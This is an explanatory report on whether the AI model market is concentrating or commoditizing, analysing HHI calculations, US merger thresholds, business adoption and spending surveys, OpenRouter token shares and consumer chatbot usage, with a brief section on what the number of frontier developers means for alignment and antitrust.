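# Whether AI model markets concentrate or commoditize, and what the evidence means for alignment strategies

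## What it means for a model market to concentrate or commoditize

A large AI model is a program that learns from large amounts of text, images and code, and can answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks. Organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek train these models and sell access to them. People who use a chatbot usually pay a subscription or use it for free. Businesses that build a model into their own software send it requests through an interface called an API. They pay by the token, a unit of text about three-quarters of an English word long.

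Researchers disagree about where this market will settle. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares the end state to the electricity grid, with several suppliers, prices close to those of a commodity, and most of the value going to users. Korinek and Vipra, in 2025 work that Akimitsu (2026) discusses in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the market tends towards a few firms because the need for computing power, data and skilled staff gives larger firms an advantage. The two views partly address different questions, because the number of sellers in a market is separate from the margin they can charge.

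### Who sells what to whom

The supply chain begins with chipmakers, which sell accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, to companies that own data centres. Few firms can make them. According to Akimitsu's figures for 2025, one firm supplies about 86% of accelerators, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. Cloud companies buy the chips and rent out computing time on them. The three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, held 63% of the cloud market in 2025.

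Developers use that computing time, or their own data centres, to train models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) map the rest of the chain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. The developer of a closed model keeps the trained parameters (the "weights") private and sells access directly or through licensed partners. In late 2025, Google sold its Gemini models only through its own platform, while customers could get Anthropic's Claude from Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with the hardware can run them. By December 2025, models from 75 open-weight developers and 10 closed ones had appeared on OpenRouter, with the number of closed developers unchanged since April.

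Inference providers run trained models for customers. They include the big clouds, many developers, and specialists such as Together AI, Cerebras and Groq, which typically host only open-weight models. Providers price by the million tokens and charge more for the text a model generates than for the text a customer sends, because a model reads a prompt in a single pass but writes its answer token by token. Between November 2024 and December 2025, the number of providers that had appeared on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90. A provider needs no contract with the developer to host an open-weight model, so by late 2025 fourteen of these models each had at least ten hosts selling the same weights and competing on price and speed. Most closed models had a single seller, and their prices tended to stay at launch levels.

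Aggregators put many providers behind one interface. OpenRouter, the leading one, gives customers access to hundreds of models through a single account and can send each request to whichever host is cheapest or fastest. It charges a 5.5% fee when a customer buys credit. It also publishes usage figures, which are unusually valuable to researchers, but its customers are mostly app developers and lean towards startups. Programming made up nearly half of the recent traffic that Demirer and colleagues observed there.

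Applications sit at the end of the chain. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, call the companies that build them "deployers". Deployers buy tokens and sell finished products to users. Cursor, for example, combines models from several developers with its own instructions and tools for writing code. Notion, which makes workspace software, built one of its features on Anthropic's API.

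One company can hold several of these positions at once. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, supplies chips that Anthropic uses to train its models, and resells those models to its cloud customers. OpenAI sells API access to application companies and competes with some of them for users through ChatGPT. Saying that "the AI market" is concentrated therefore means little unless the claim specifies which layer is concentrated.

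### Few sellers and thin margins can go together

Concentration is the degree to which a few sellers hold most of a market. Commoditization is the process by which rival products become interchangeable, so their prices fall towards the cost of supplying them. *Toward an understanding of industry commoditization* (Reimann, Schilke and Thomas, 2010) characterises it by four changes: products grow more alike, customers become more sensitive to price, switching gets easier, and the industry becomes more stable.

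Margins are better evidence of commoditization than prices, which can fall because costs do. If the cost of running a model halves and its developer halves the price, customers pay less but the developer's percentage margin stays the same. Margins can be high or low whether there are few sellers or many.

| | Low margins | High margins |
|---|---|---|
| **Few sellers** | Two developers whose models customers cannot tell apart | One or two developers whose models no rival can match |
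| **Many sellers** | Dozens of providers hosting the same open-weight model | Ten developers, each clearly best at a different kind of work |

The top-left cell surprises people most. Suppose two developers sell interchangeable models, and each spends $1 to process a million tokens. If the first charges $3, the second can charge $2.90 and take every customer. The first then does better charging $2.80 than having no customers, and the undercutting continues until both prices are close to $1. This argument, which goes back to the nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, requires that customers can switch freely, that either seller has enough chips to serve the whole market, and that the two don't collude. Where chips are scarce, prices can stay well above cost even if the products are identical.

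An example of the bottom-right cell is a law firm that may pay $5 per million tokens for the model that makes the fewest mistakes in contracts. The nine other models on sale are of little use to the firm if their strengths are chemistry or writing code. This can happen even when the models have equal overall test scores. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers who compete for rank on public leaderboards, and finds that they can converge in overall performance while each keeps its own strengths. In the paper's data, too, developers improved most where they lagged, but lasting differences between task categories remained.

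"Margin" here means price minus the cost of running the model. Training is a separate, one-off cost, and thin margins make it hard to recover. A hypothetical developer that spent $1 billion on training and earns 50 cents over running cost on each million tokens would have to sell 2,000 trillion tokens to recover that cost. (OpenRouter handled a little over 100 trillion in 2025.) If competition cut the margin to 10 cents, the developer would have to sell 10,000 trillion. Some developers in that position would stop training new models, leaving fewer developers in the market. Commoditization can therefore lead to concentration, and *Escaping the Doghouse* (2015), from the BCG Henderson Institute, lists industry consolidation among the usual warning signs that a market is commoditizing.

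### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares, with each share *s* in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. If *n* firms have equal shares, each holds 100/*n* per cent, and the sum comes to 10,000/*n*. Turning that round gives a more intuitive number, the count of equal firms that would produce the same index:

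equivalent number of equal firms = 10,000 / HHI

If four developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, equivalent to about 3.3 equal firms. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so four unequal firms count as fewer than four. If the two smallest merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares, 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, and the equivalent number of firms drops to 2.9.

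The index can change a good deal depending on how it treats small firms that a source groups as "other" and what it counts as one participant. Akimitsu adds nothing to the index for the "other" group, as if it consisted of countless tiny firms, which makes the result a lower bound. If that group holds 30% of the market, treating it as a single firm would add 900 points. When Akimitsu counts frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) by the organisation that released them, the index stays near 500. When the models are counted by country, it is above 5,000, because nearly all of those organisations are American or Chinese.

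Most writers use thresholds from US merger policy. *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023 defines a market as "highly concentrated" if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The agencies presume a merger unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30% of the market. The companies can rebut this presumption with evidence. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explainer classifies markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as "moderately concentrated".

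Older sources often use the 2010 guidelines, which had looser bands. Under those, "moderately concentrated" meant 1,500 to 2,500 and "highly concentrated" meant above 2,500, with a presumption against a merger only if it added more than 200 points (Paul Weiss, *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*). The 2023 version returned to the thresholds used from 1982 to 2010. After the change of administration, FTC chairman Ferguson kept it in effect until the agencies adopt a revision, in a 2025 memo to staff titled *Merger Guidelines*. In July 2026, *Merger control under the second Trump administration* (Global Legal Post) reported that both agencies had retained it, with later changes still possible.

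*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports an HHI of 2,086 for the first quarter of 2026 and labels the market "moderately concentrated". That label fits the 2010 bands, but under the guidelines now in force, a market with an HHI of 2,086 is highly concentrated.

The thresholds only guide the agencies' merger reviews and, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes, do not bind courts. A developer that pushes the index past 1,800 by winning customers triggers no presumption. A high index also doesn't prove that firms have pricing power. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, and that the reason has to be judged market by market. In the extreme case, shown in the top-left cell of the table, two equal firms score 5,000 and may earn almost nothing on each sale.

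### What each outcome predicts

Since few sellers can still have thin margins, the useful contrast is between concentration that brings pricing power and commoditization. They predict different things.

| | Concentration with pricing power | Commoditization |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares** | The leaders' combined share rises and then holds | Shares follow price, and a seller that charges more than its rivals loses customers |
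| **Prices** | The price of a fixed level of capability stays well above the cost of serving it | Equally capable models sell at nearly the same price, close to that cost |
| **Switching** | Customers stay even when a rival offers the same for less | Customers move for small savings |
| **Entry** | High margins fail to attract new developers, because the cost of entry or customers' lock-in keeps them out | New sellers arrive until the margin is gone, and then the weakest leave |

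Any single observation of a model market can mislead, and low prices are the most likely to. Xu and colleagues built a two-period model in which a developer sells to an application company and a rival developer arrives in the second period. The application company learns the first model's quirks by using it, which makes it less inclined to switch. When this learning effect is strong enough, the first developer does best by charging little at the start, so that the customer builds up experience, and then collecting fees once the customer no longer wants to leave. An observer who saw cheap tokens in the first period might conclude that models had become a commodity. Customers' behavior once a good alternative appears is better evidence.

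A model market can be highly competitive even when market shares are stable. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an open-weight release can hold down the prices of closed models even if nobody switches to it, because closed developers have to take into account that their customers could switch.

Rapid turnover among market leaders is harder to classify. It seems to count against lasting dominance by one firm. But under Reimann and colleagues' definition, markets become more stable as they commoditize, and if customers rush to each new and better model, the products still differ. Turnover is evidence of commoditization only if customers are switching to get a lower price.

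### Why the number of developers matters for alignment

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers often have to give up time, money or performance to make a model safer. If one developer is far ahead, an alignment plan can focus on what that company does with its lead and who oversees it. If ten developers can build similarly capable models, a plan has to work for all ten, including any whose weights are already public and can't be recalled, and a company that spends more on safety than its competitors may lose customers to them. The relevant number is how many developers are at the frontier, which can be small even when ninety companies host models. Several developers might also try to agree on common limits, but agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. AI companies have already asked Washington for exemptions to make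 such agreements, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that were also asking for more safety regulation.

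## Who holds the business market, by tokens, spending and customers

In November 2025, OpenAI had more than twice as many paying customers as Anthropic among the American firms in one large dataset. A survey that month estimated that Anthropic earned about 50% more than OpenAI from selling businesses access to its models. Both can be right, because a developer with fewer customers can earn more if those customers spend enough.

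Three common measures of a developer's size are its token share (the percentage of all tokens that it processes), its spending share (the percentage of all spending that goes to it), and its adoption rate (the percentage of firms that pay it anything). These measures can differ widely. Suppose one developer sells 1 million tokens to a single bank at $5 per million, and a rival sells 9 million to thirty small firms at 25 cents per million. The first developer has 10% of the tokens and one of the 31 customers, but 69% of the spending ($5 out of $7.25).

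Databricks, whose gateway software carries companies' requests to outside models, publishes token and spending shares for its own traffic. It calculates spending by multiplying tokens by each developer's list price, so the spending figures don't reflect discounts that large customers negotiate.

### Paying customers

Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, can see which AI developers its customers pay. Its monthly index covers more than 85,000 US businesses, and Ramp counts a firm as an adopter if it paid anything for an AI product that month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Ramp includes card payments and invoices, so staff chatbot subscriptions count as well as API bills. Its customers are disproportionately technology companies, so its adoption rates are probably higher than those of US businesses as a whole.

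The index also misses free tools such as Google's Gemini, AI features inside other software, and how heavily a firm uses what it buys, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A firm with one $20 subscription counts as much as a firm that spends millions.

Anthropic started far behind OpenAI in business adoption but passed it in April 2026. Its share of firms rose from 7% in March 2025 to 14.3% in October, when OpenAI had 35.8% (Ramp, *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*). In November, OpenAI slipped to 34.8% while Anthropic gained a little under a point (Ramp, *Business AI adoption flatlines*). Anthropic reached 19.5% in January 2026 (Ramp, *Anthropic's breakout month*) and led OpenAI by 34.4% to 32.3% in April (Ramp, *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*). In October 2026, the newest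 month with figures, Anthropic had 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% and SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, 6.3%, according to Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Any AI product |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | 44.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | 46.8% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | 50.6% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% |

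OpenAI's apparent recovery between April and October may not be real. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, from July, puts OpenAI at 39.5%, almost unchanged from the month before, and Anthropic at 42.4%. If the April figure was also right, OpenAI would have had to gain about seven points within a month or two and then stop. The data FRED Blog described in October show OpenAI roughly level since late 2025, with no sharp dip and jump. Ramp may have revised its sample or method after April. Anthropic leads in the April, July and October figures, but a revision could change the month in which it overtook OpenAI.

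When Ramp published the April figures in May, it cautioned against treating Anthropic as the definitive leader, citing frequent outages, usage limits, and the chance that customers would switch to cheaper models to cut costs. By October, Anthropic's lead had grown from 2.1 points to 4.2. But Kharazian found that firms' spending on tokens rose faster that month at OpenAI (2.1%) than at Anthropic (0.5%).

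SpaceXAI gained 2.2 percentage points in October, and Kharazian expects it to become the third main competitor and push prices down. Its 6.3% share is close to the 7% that Anthropic had in March 2025, and Anthropic took the lead thirteen months later. Anthropic's growth is only one precedent, but it shows how quickly a small vendor can grow in this market.

Google's adoption rate among Ramp's firms was only 4.5% in January 2026, although Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated its share of business spending on model APIs at 21% in late 2025. Free use of Gemini explains part of the low adoption rate. Some firms may also pay for Gemini as part of a larger Google Cloud bill, which would make the purchase hard to identify in payment records.

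These rates can't be used to calculate an HHI, because one firm can pay several developers. In October the rates for Anthropic and OpenAI added up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of firms paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% of firms paid both. The rates also don't measure how much each firm spends. By Kharazian's figures, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the two developers' revenue from Ramp customers.

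### Spending

Two venture capital firms have surveyed companies about how they divide their AI spending, and each found that a company in its own portfolio was ahead. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has invested in OpenAI. Both disclose these investments with their results.

*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report for Menlo by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), estimates that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The remaining 12% went to Meta's Llama, Cohere, Mistral and smaller developers. The survey covered 495 US decision-makers, all at companies that already used AI tools, and ran from 7 to 25 November 2025.

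Respondents reported what share of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo gave larger applications more weight and checked the results against public financial figures where it could find them. The 40% is therefore an estimate of spending based on workloads, not a total of actual bills. It could be wrong if, for example, one developer's customers pay much more per unit of work than another's and the adjustment doesn't fully capture this.

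The three named shares give an HHI of 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770. The other 12% adds almost nothing if it is split among many tiny developers, 72 points if two developers have 6% each (for a total of 2,842), and 144 points if a single developer has it all (for a total of 2,914). In each case the market is about as concentrated as one with three and a half equal firms.

In the a16z survey, OpenAI leads instead, with about 56% of spending (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). The respondents were 100 senior executives at companies on the Global 2000 list. Every company had at least $500 million in annual revenue, and more than half had over 10,000 employees. About 78% used OpenAI's models in live business systems, compared with 44% for Anthropic's.

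OpenAI's 56% share alone adds 56² = 3,136 points to the HHI. The other 44% could add anything from almost nothing to 1,936 points, so the HHI is between 3,136 and 5,072. If Anthropic and Google split the remainder evenly, the HHI would be 4,104, equivalent to about 2.4 equal-sized firms. The leader differs between the two surveys, but in both the HHI is well above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US merger guidelines.

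Much of the disagreement probably arises because the investors surveyed different kinds of companies. Wang and colleagues left out AI coding startups, which buy large numbers of tokens and are among Anthropic's best customers. Menlo included startups and estimated that Anthropic had 54% of the coding market to OpenAI's 21%. Coding accounts for a large part of all spending. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department.

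A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose big companies spend $600 million on models, and OpenAI gets 56% of it ($336 million) and Anthropic 20% ($120 million). Coding startups spend another $400 million, and Anthropic gets 80% of that ($320 million) and OpenAI 10% ($40 million). A survey of only the big companies would show OpenAI far ahead, even though Anthropic leads by $440 million to $376 million across both groups.

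The two surveys also cover different purchases. Menlo's shares are for APIs, and its estimate of total spending leaves out what companies pay clouds such as Amazon's and Microsoft's for running models. Wang and colleagues counted a company as using OpenAI whether it bought access directly or through a cloud. Including cloud customers could favor either OpenAI or Anthropic, since Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and Amazon sells Anthropic's. Wang and colleagues found OpenAI strongest in general chatbots, internal search and customer support, which were the uses large companies started with. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, and Google did well in most uses except coding.

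Sampling error matters less than these choices, at least for the adoption figures. A random sample of 100 companies would have a margin of error of about eight points on OpenAI's 78%, much less than its lead over Anthropic. But the firm that ran the survey picked respondents from its own database rather than at random, and a16z acknowledges that they may be more advanced users of AI than large companies in general.

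a16z also checked its adoption figures against a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies from the data firm Yipit. In that panel, around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. This is good evidence that OpenAI had more large customers at the time. It doesn't confirm the 56% spending share, which rests on what the executives reported.

It is hard to know how much the investors' stakes influenced the results. Both firms hired outside companies to run their surveys, but choosing whom to survey can favour a portfolio company even if no one alters the numbers. Menlo's figure is the better guide to API spending in the United States, including spending by startups, while a16z's is the better guide to spending by large multinationals. Both surveys predate most of Anthropic's rise among Ramp's customers.

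### Tokens and turnover among the leaders

OpenRouter's daily token counts are the most detailed data on how often the leader changes. Demirer and colleagues used them to follow each developer's share through 2025. The largest developer held 25% to 50% of tokens, and the second-largest held 15% to 30%. These ranges stayed fairly stable while the companies in the top two positions changed.

Anthropic peaked at 50% early in the year, after it released Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Google then moved ahead with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, reaching just over 40% by the middle of the year. DeepSeek peaked at 20%. In late August xAI, now SpaceXAI, released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast programming model. It took share from both Google and Anthropic and held first place for part of the year.

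Individual models gained and lost share even faster. The ten most used models in December 2025 had about 60% of all tokens, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had been released by February. Much of this turnover came from developers replacing their own models. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed little. In programming, the leading model changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 and then to 4, all of them Anthropic's. Changes in the ranking of models therefore exaggerate how often developers lose their position.

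A developer can also lose token share without losing customers. Demirer and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 grew quickly without users immediately switching away from other models. If a new model brings in new traffic, its rivals' share falls even if they process as many tokens as before. Changes in share are therefore weak evidence that customers treat models as interchangeable.

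Overall shares also don't show how concentrated particular uses are. Demirer and colleagues calculated the HHI for each category of use on OpenRouter, averaged over 2025. Many categories, including programming, health and marketing, scored between 3,000 and 5,000, equivalent to two or three equal-sized firms. Translation scored close to 8,000, about what two developers would produce if one had 89% of the tokens and the other 11%.

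The index for all uses together was much lower, because different developers led in different uses. Suppose two uses generate the same number of tokens, and one developer has 80% of the first while its only rival has 80% of the second. The index is 80² + 20² = 6,800 for each use, but 50² + 50² = 5,000 for both together, because each developer has half of all the tokens.

In late 2025 Google led in just over half of the categories, and Anthropic had led in programming until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived. Demirer and colleagues do not present these categories as separate markets in the legal sense. A company that dislikes the leading translation model can still choose from many others. But the figures fit with developers having different strengths, which would let each charge more to the customers who need its strength. Translation is a partial exception. It was the most concentrated category, with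 one dominant seller, yet users paid an average of just $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimization.

The 2026 version of the study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, still finds that the leading models and developers change often and that no single model dominates across uses.

OpenRouter is a poor guide to shares of the whole market, as Demirer and colleagues warn. Its customers lean towards startups, and a company that buys directly from OpenAI or through its usual cloud provider doesn't appear in the data. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, whose main closed models then came from OpenAI and xAI, processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter handled all year. OpenAI's modest position on OpenRouter in 2025 is therefore compatible with its lead among large companies in the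 a16z survey.

Promotions can also distort the counts. Some providers offer models for free, and the researchers excluded free requests where appropriate, but some may remain in the data. Developers also test unreleased models on OpenRouter under other names, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, which first appeared there as "Optimus Alpha".

By mid-2026 OpenRouter's traffic was less concentrated. Akimitsu reports that on 20 July the largest developer had 19% of tokens, no other reached 16%, and Chinese open-weight models accounted for about two-thirds of activity. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 1,149, equivalent to 8.7 equal firms. That HHI is a lower bound and the data cover only one day, but the leader's 19% is below any leader's share that Demirer and colleagues observed in 2025.

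### Whether concentration has fallen

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates the largest decline in market concentration, with the HHI falling from 4,558 in the first quarter of 2023 to 3,215 a year later, 2,290 in early 2025 and 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share drops from 65% to 34% over the same period, while DeepSeek's rises from zero to 13% within 18 months.

The evidence behind those shares is thin. The paper draws on prices for 318 models on OpenRouter, Epoch AI's records of how developers trained their models, and 62 prices that its author compiled from vendors' pages and other sources. None of these datasets measures sales. In the limitations section, the author acknowledges using proxies to estimate market shares because transaction volumes were unavailable, but does not identify the proxies, so readers cannot tell whether a share of 34% refers to tokens, revenue or something else.

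OpenAI's falling share more than accounts for the decline in the index. Its contribution drops by 3,069 points, from 65² = 4,225 in 2023 to 34² = 1,156 in 2026, while the whole index falls by only 2,472 because the other developers' combined contribution rises. If the 2023 estimate for OpenAI is too high, much of the decline disappears. Menlo put OpenAI at 50% that year, which would contribute only 2,500 points. DeepSeek's 13% is also far above the 1% that Menlo found in mid-2025, although it is plausible as a share of tokens on OpenRouter.

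Even if the shares are correct, the paper's conclusion that antitrust intervention has become less urgent is doubtful. It relies on the older threshold of 2,500 points, and every index value in the paper is above the current threshold of 1,800.

Menlo's surveys go back to 2023, so they provide a rough check on the trend. Menlo Ventures (2025) also published shares from a survey of 150 technical leaders conducted in June and July 2025. In the table, the lower HHI figure is calculated by assuming that developers without a published share each have a tiny one, and the higher figure by treating them as a single firm.

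| | 2023 | Mid-2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| **Anthropic** | 12% | 32% | 40% |
| **Google** | 7% | 20% | 21% |
| **These three combined** | 69% | 77% | 88% |
| **HHI** | 2,693–3,654 | 2,131–2,300 | 2,770–2,914 |

In Menlo's 2024 report, quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI's share was 34% and Anthropic's was 24%. Menlo's figures are not strictly comparable over time, because the mid-2025 figures measure usage while the November figures estimate spending, and the later survey was more than three times as large. This change in method could explain part of the rise in the index during 2025. Still, nothing in Menlo's figures suggests that concentration halved after 2023.

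Other indices are much lower, but they don't measure sales. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts supply relationships between organisations and finds that AI models are as concentrated as a market of about 28 equal firms, or an HHI of roughly 360. The paper notes that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. Akimitsu's index of about 500 for frontier models counts releases, whether or not anyone paid for them. It can be low even if a few developers earn most of the money, because many others also release models.

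Menlo's figures suggest that this happened between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's share fell by almost half, but Anthropic and Google together gained more than OpenAI lost, and everyone else's combined share fell from 31% to 12%.

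## Who holds the consumer chatbot market

OpenAI still leads the consumer market, though by much less than it used to. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers in early December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The subscriber total includes business plans, so it isn't comparable with the 50 million consumer subscribers OpenAI announced in February. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

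### User counts and web visits

| | ChatGPT | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|
| **Late 2023** | 100 million weekly | – |
| **August 2024** | 200 million weekly | – |
| **July 2025** | 700 million weekly | – |
| **October 2025** | 800 million weekly | 650 million monthly |
| **Early 2026** | 900 million weekly | 750 million monthly |
| **July 2026** | 1 billion active | 950 million monthly |
| **Late 2026** | 1.2 billion weekly | 1 billion monthly |

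All of these counts come from the companies themselves. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026), Search Engine Journal and Search Engine Land report the earlier ChatGPT counts. The Gemini counts come from Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* and *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, except the July count, which comes from Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*.

Someone who opens an app once a month is included in every monthly count but in only about one weekly count out of four. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion is a weekly count and the 1 billion is a monthly one, so its lead is larger than the difference between the two figures.

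ChatGPT's growth has been uneven. It added 300 million weekly users between February and July 2025, then took a year to add another 300 million. OpenAI missed its goal of a billion users by early 2026 as competition slowed its growth, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Growth then picked up, and ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead, puts the gain at 200 million in the two months to early November.

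Web traffic is better for comparing assistants because one firm can measure them all the same way. Similarweb estimates visits using a panel of millions of internet users, data shared by websites, and public information. The table combines shares from Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in*, and two PPC Land articles, one on January's figures and one on May's.

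| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **December 2024** | 87.2% | 5.4% | – | – | – |
| **June 2025** | 76% | under 9% | 2% | – | – |
| **December 2025** | 68% | 18.2% | 2% | 2.9% | 4% |
| **January 2026** | 64.6% | 22% | – | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| **May 2026** | 52.7% | 27–28% | 8.9% | – | – |

ChatGPT's share of chatbot visits fell between June 2025 and May 2026 because its own visits stayed roughly flat while the category grew, according to Similarweb. For every 100 visits to ChatGPT, the total across all chatbot sites rose from about 132 to about 190. Gemini accounted for around 40 of those extra visits and Claude for about 14. Similarweb sells tools that help marketers follow their brands across many AI platforms, so it benefits from a fragmenting market. But the shift is large, and the measurement firm Comscore also recorded rapid growth for Claude in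 March 2026.

Market shares are different on phones. ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, according to the analytics firm Apptopia (Fortune, 2026). Gemini's share rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%. Grok's app share in January 2026 was more than four times its share of web visits.

Meta AI barely appears in web traffic data. Its site had about 8 million visits in January 2025, compared with 3.8 billion for ChatGPT's, according to Similarweb's *Free Website Traffic Checker*. Meta puts the assistant inside apps that billions of people already use, so few need to visit the site. Similarweb found that Meta AI's own app grew worldwide almost as fast as Claude's in the year to May 2026.

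DeepSeek is the only Chinese assistant in that Similarweb table. Visits to its site rose from 278 million in January 2025 to 615 million in February, then fell to 386 million by June. China's market is largely separate because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots there. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* cites a July 2025 estimate of 250 million "AI agent users" in China, but that national total doesn't measure the shares of individual assistants such as ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen.

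### What the counts leave out

*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, by the OECD's AI team, uses Similarweb data to estimate what share of the population visits chatbot sites in 37 countries. The average rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. These figures exclude people who use chatbots only through apps, and any use of AI inside other products.

Website visitor counts miss a lot of chatbot use because they exclude apps. Similarweb counted an average of 655 million monthly visitors to all generative AI sites in the year to May 2026, while OpenAI alone reported more than 900 million weekly users in February.

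Google's count for the Gemini app probably covers only the standalone product, according to 9to5Google, so it would leave out people who use Google's AI through Search. AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, had over 1 billion monthly users in July 2026, according to Free Press Journal. The AI summaries above ordinary search results reached more than 2 billion people a month in October 2025, according to DataReportal. If reading one of those summaries counts as using an assistant, Google has the larger audience.

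Web visits also undercount the use of chatbots built into office software. Microsoft's Copilot had 1.2% of chatbot web visits in December 2025, but that figure leaves out its use inside Word and Excel. The OECD team found that Copilot's visitors also tend to visit other Microsoft sites, and that older people use it more. The team suggests built-in links and employer-paid subscriptions as possible reasons.

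### How many assistants people use

Visit shares can't show how many people use both ChatGPT and Gemini. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked people in late 2025 which assistants they had actively used in the past six months. The 170 respondents with complete answers named an average of 2.83 assistants, with 82.4% naming at least two and 52.9% at least three.

The 170 came from the survey's second wave of 237 respondents. (The first wave, of 151, left DeepSeek and Mistral off its list of options.) For each assistant they used, respondents rated their satisfaction, gave their reasons for choosing it, and said whether they had switched from another.

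These percentages are almost certainly too high for the general public. Awan and colleagues recruited mostly through AI and technology groups on Reddit and through professional networks. About 80% of respondents used AI daily, and 28% were software engineers. The six-month window also includes light use, so someone who used ChatGPT every day and tried Gemini for a week would count as using two assistants.

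The OECD team found that people who visit smaller chatbots almost always visit ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as well. This is useful independent evidence of overlap, but most people use those three, and the finding doesn't show how many ChatGPT users ever use another chatbot.

Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, but they didn't measure those costs, and people may use several assistants for different reasons. Among 45 Claude users, those who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude (correlation −0.39), so some may have been looking for a replacement. Most people who had switched came from ChatGPT, including 11 of the 14 who moved to Claude and 18 of the 21 who moved to Gemini.

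### What could tie people to one assistant

Habit and brand favor the assistant a person tries first, usually ChatGPT. The person gets used to it and stops comparing, so a rival has to be noticeably better before they try it. Awan and colleagues' survey offers some evidence for this. Of the 139 people who rated ChatGPT, the 100 who had started with it gave it an average of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 from the 39 who had started elsewhere. Selection could explain part of the gap, because people who began with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it before the survey.

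OpenAI's own data show that users send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). This may reflect habit, but better models could produce the same increase. Newer rivals can build habits too. The share of new Claude users still using it after six months rose from 25% to 45%, Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*. ChatGPT's flat visit count suggests that habit helped it keep its existing web use, while most of the growth went elsewhere.

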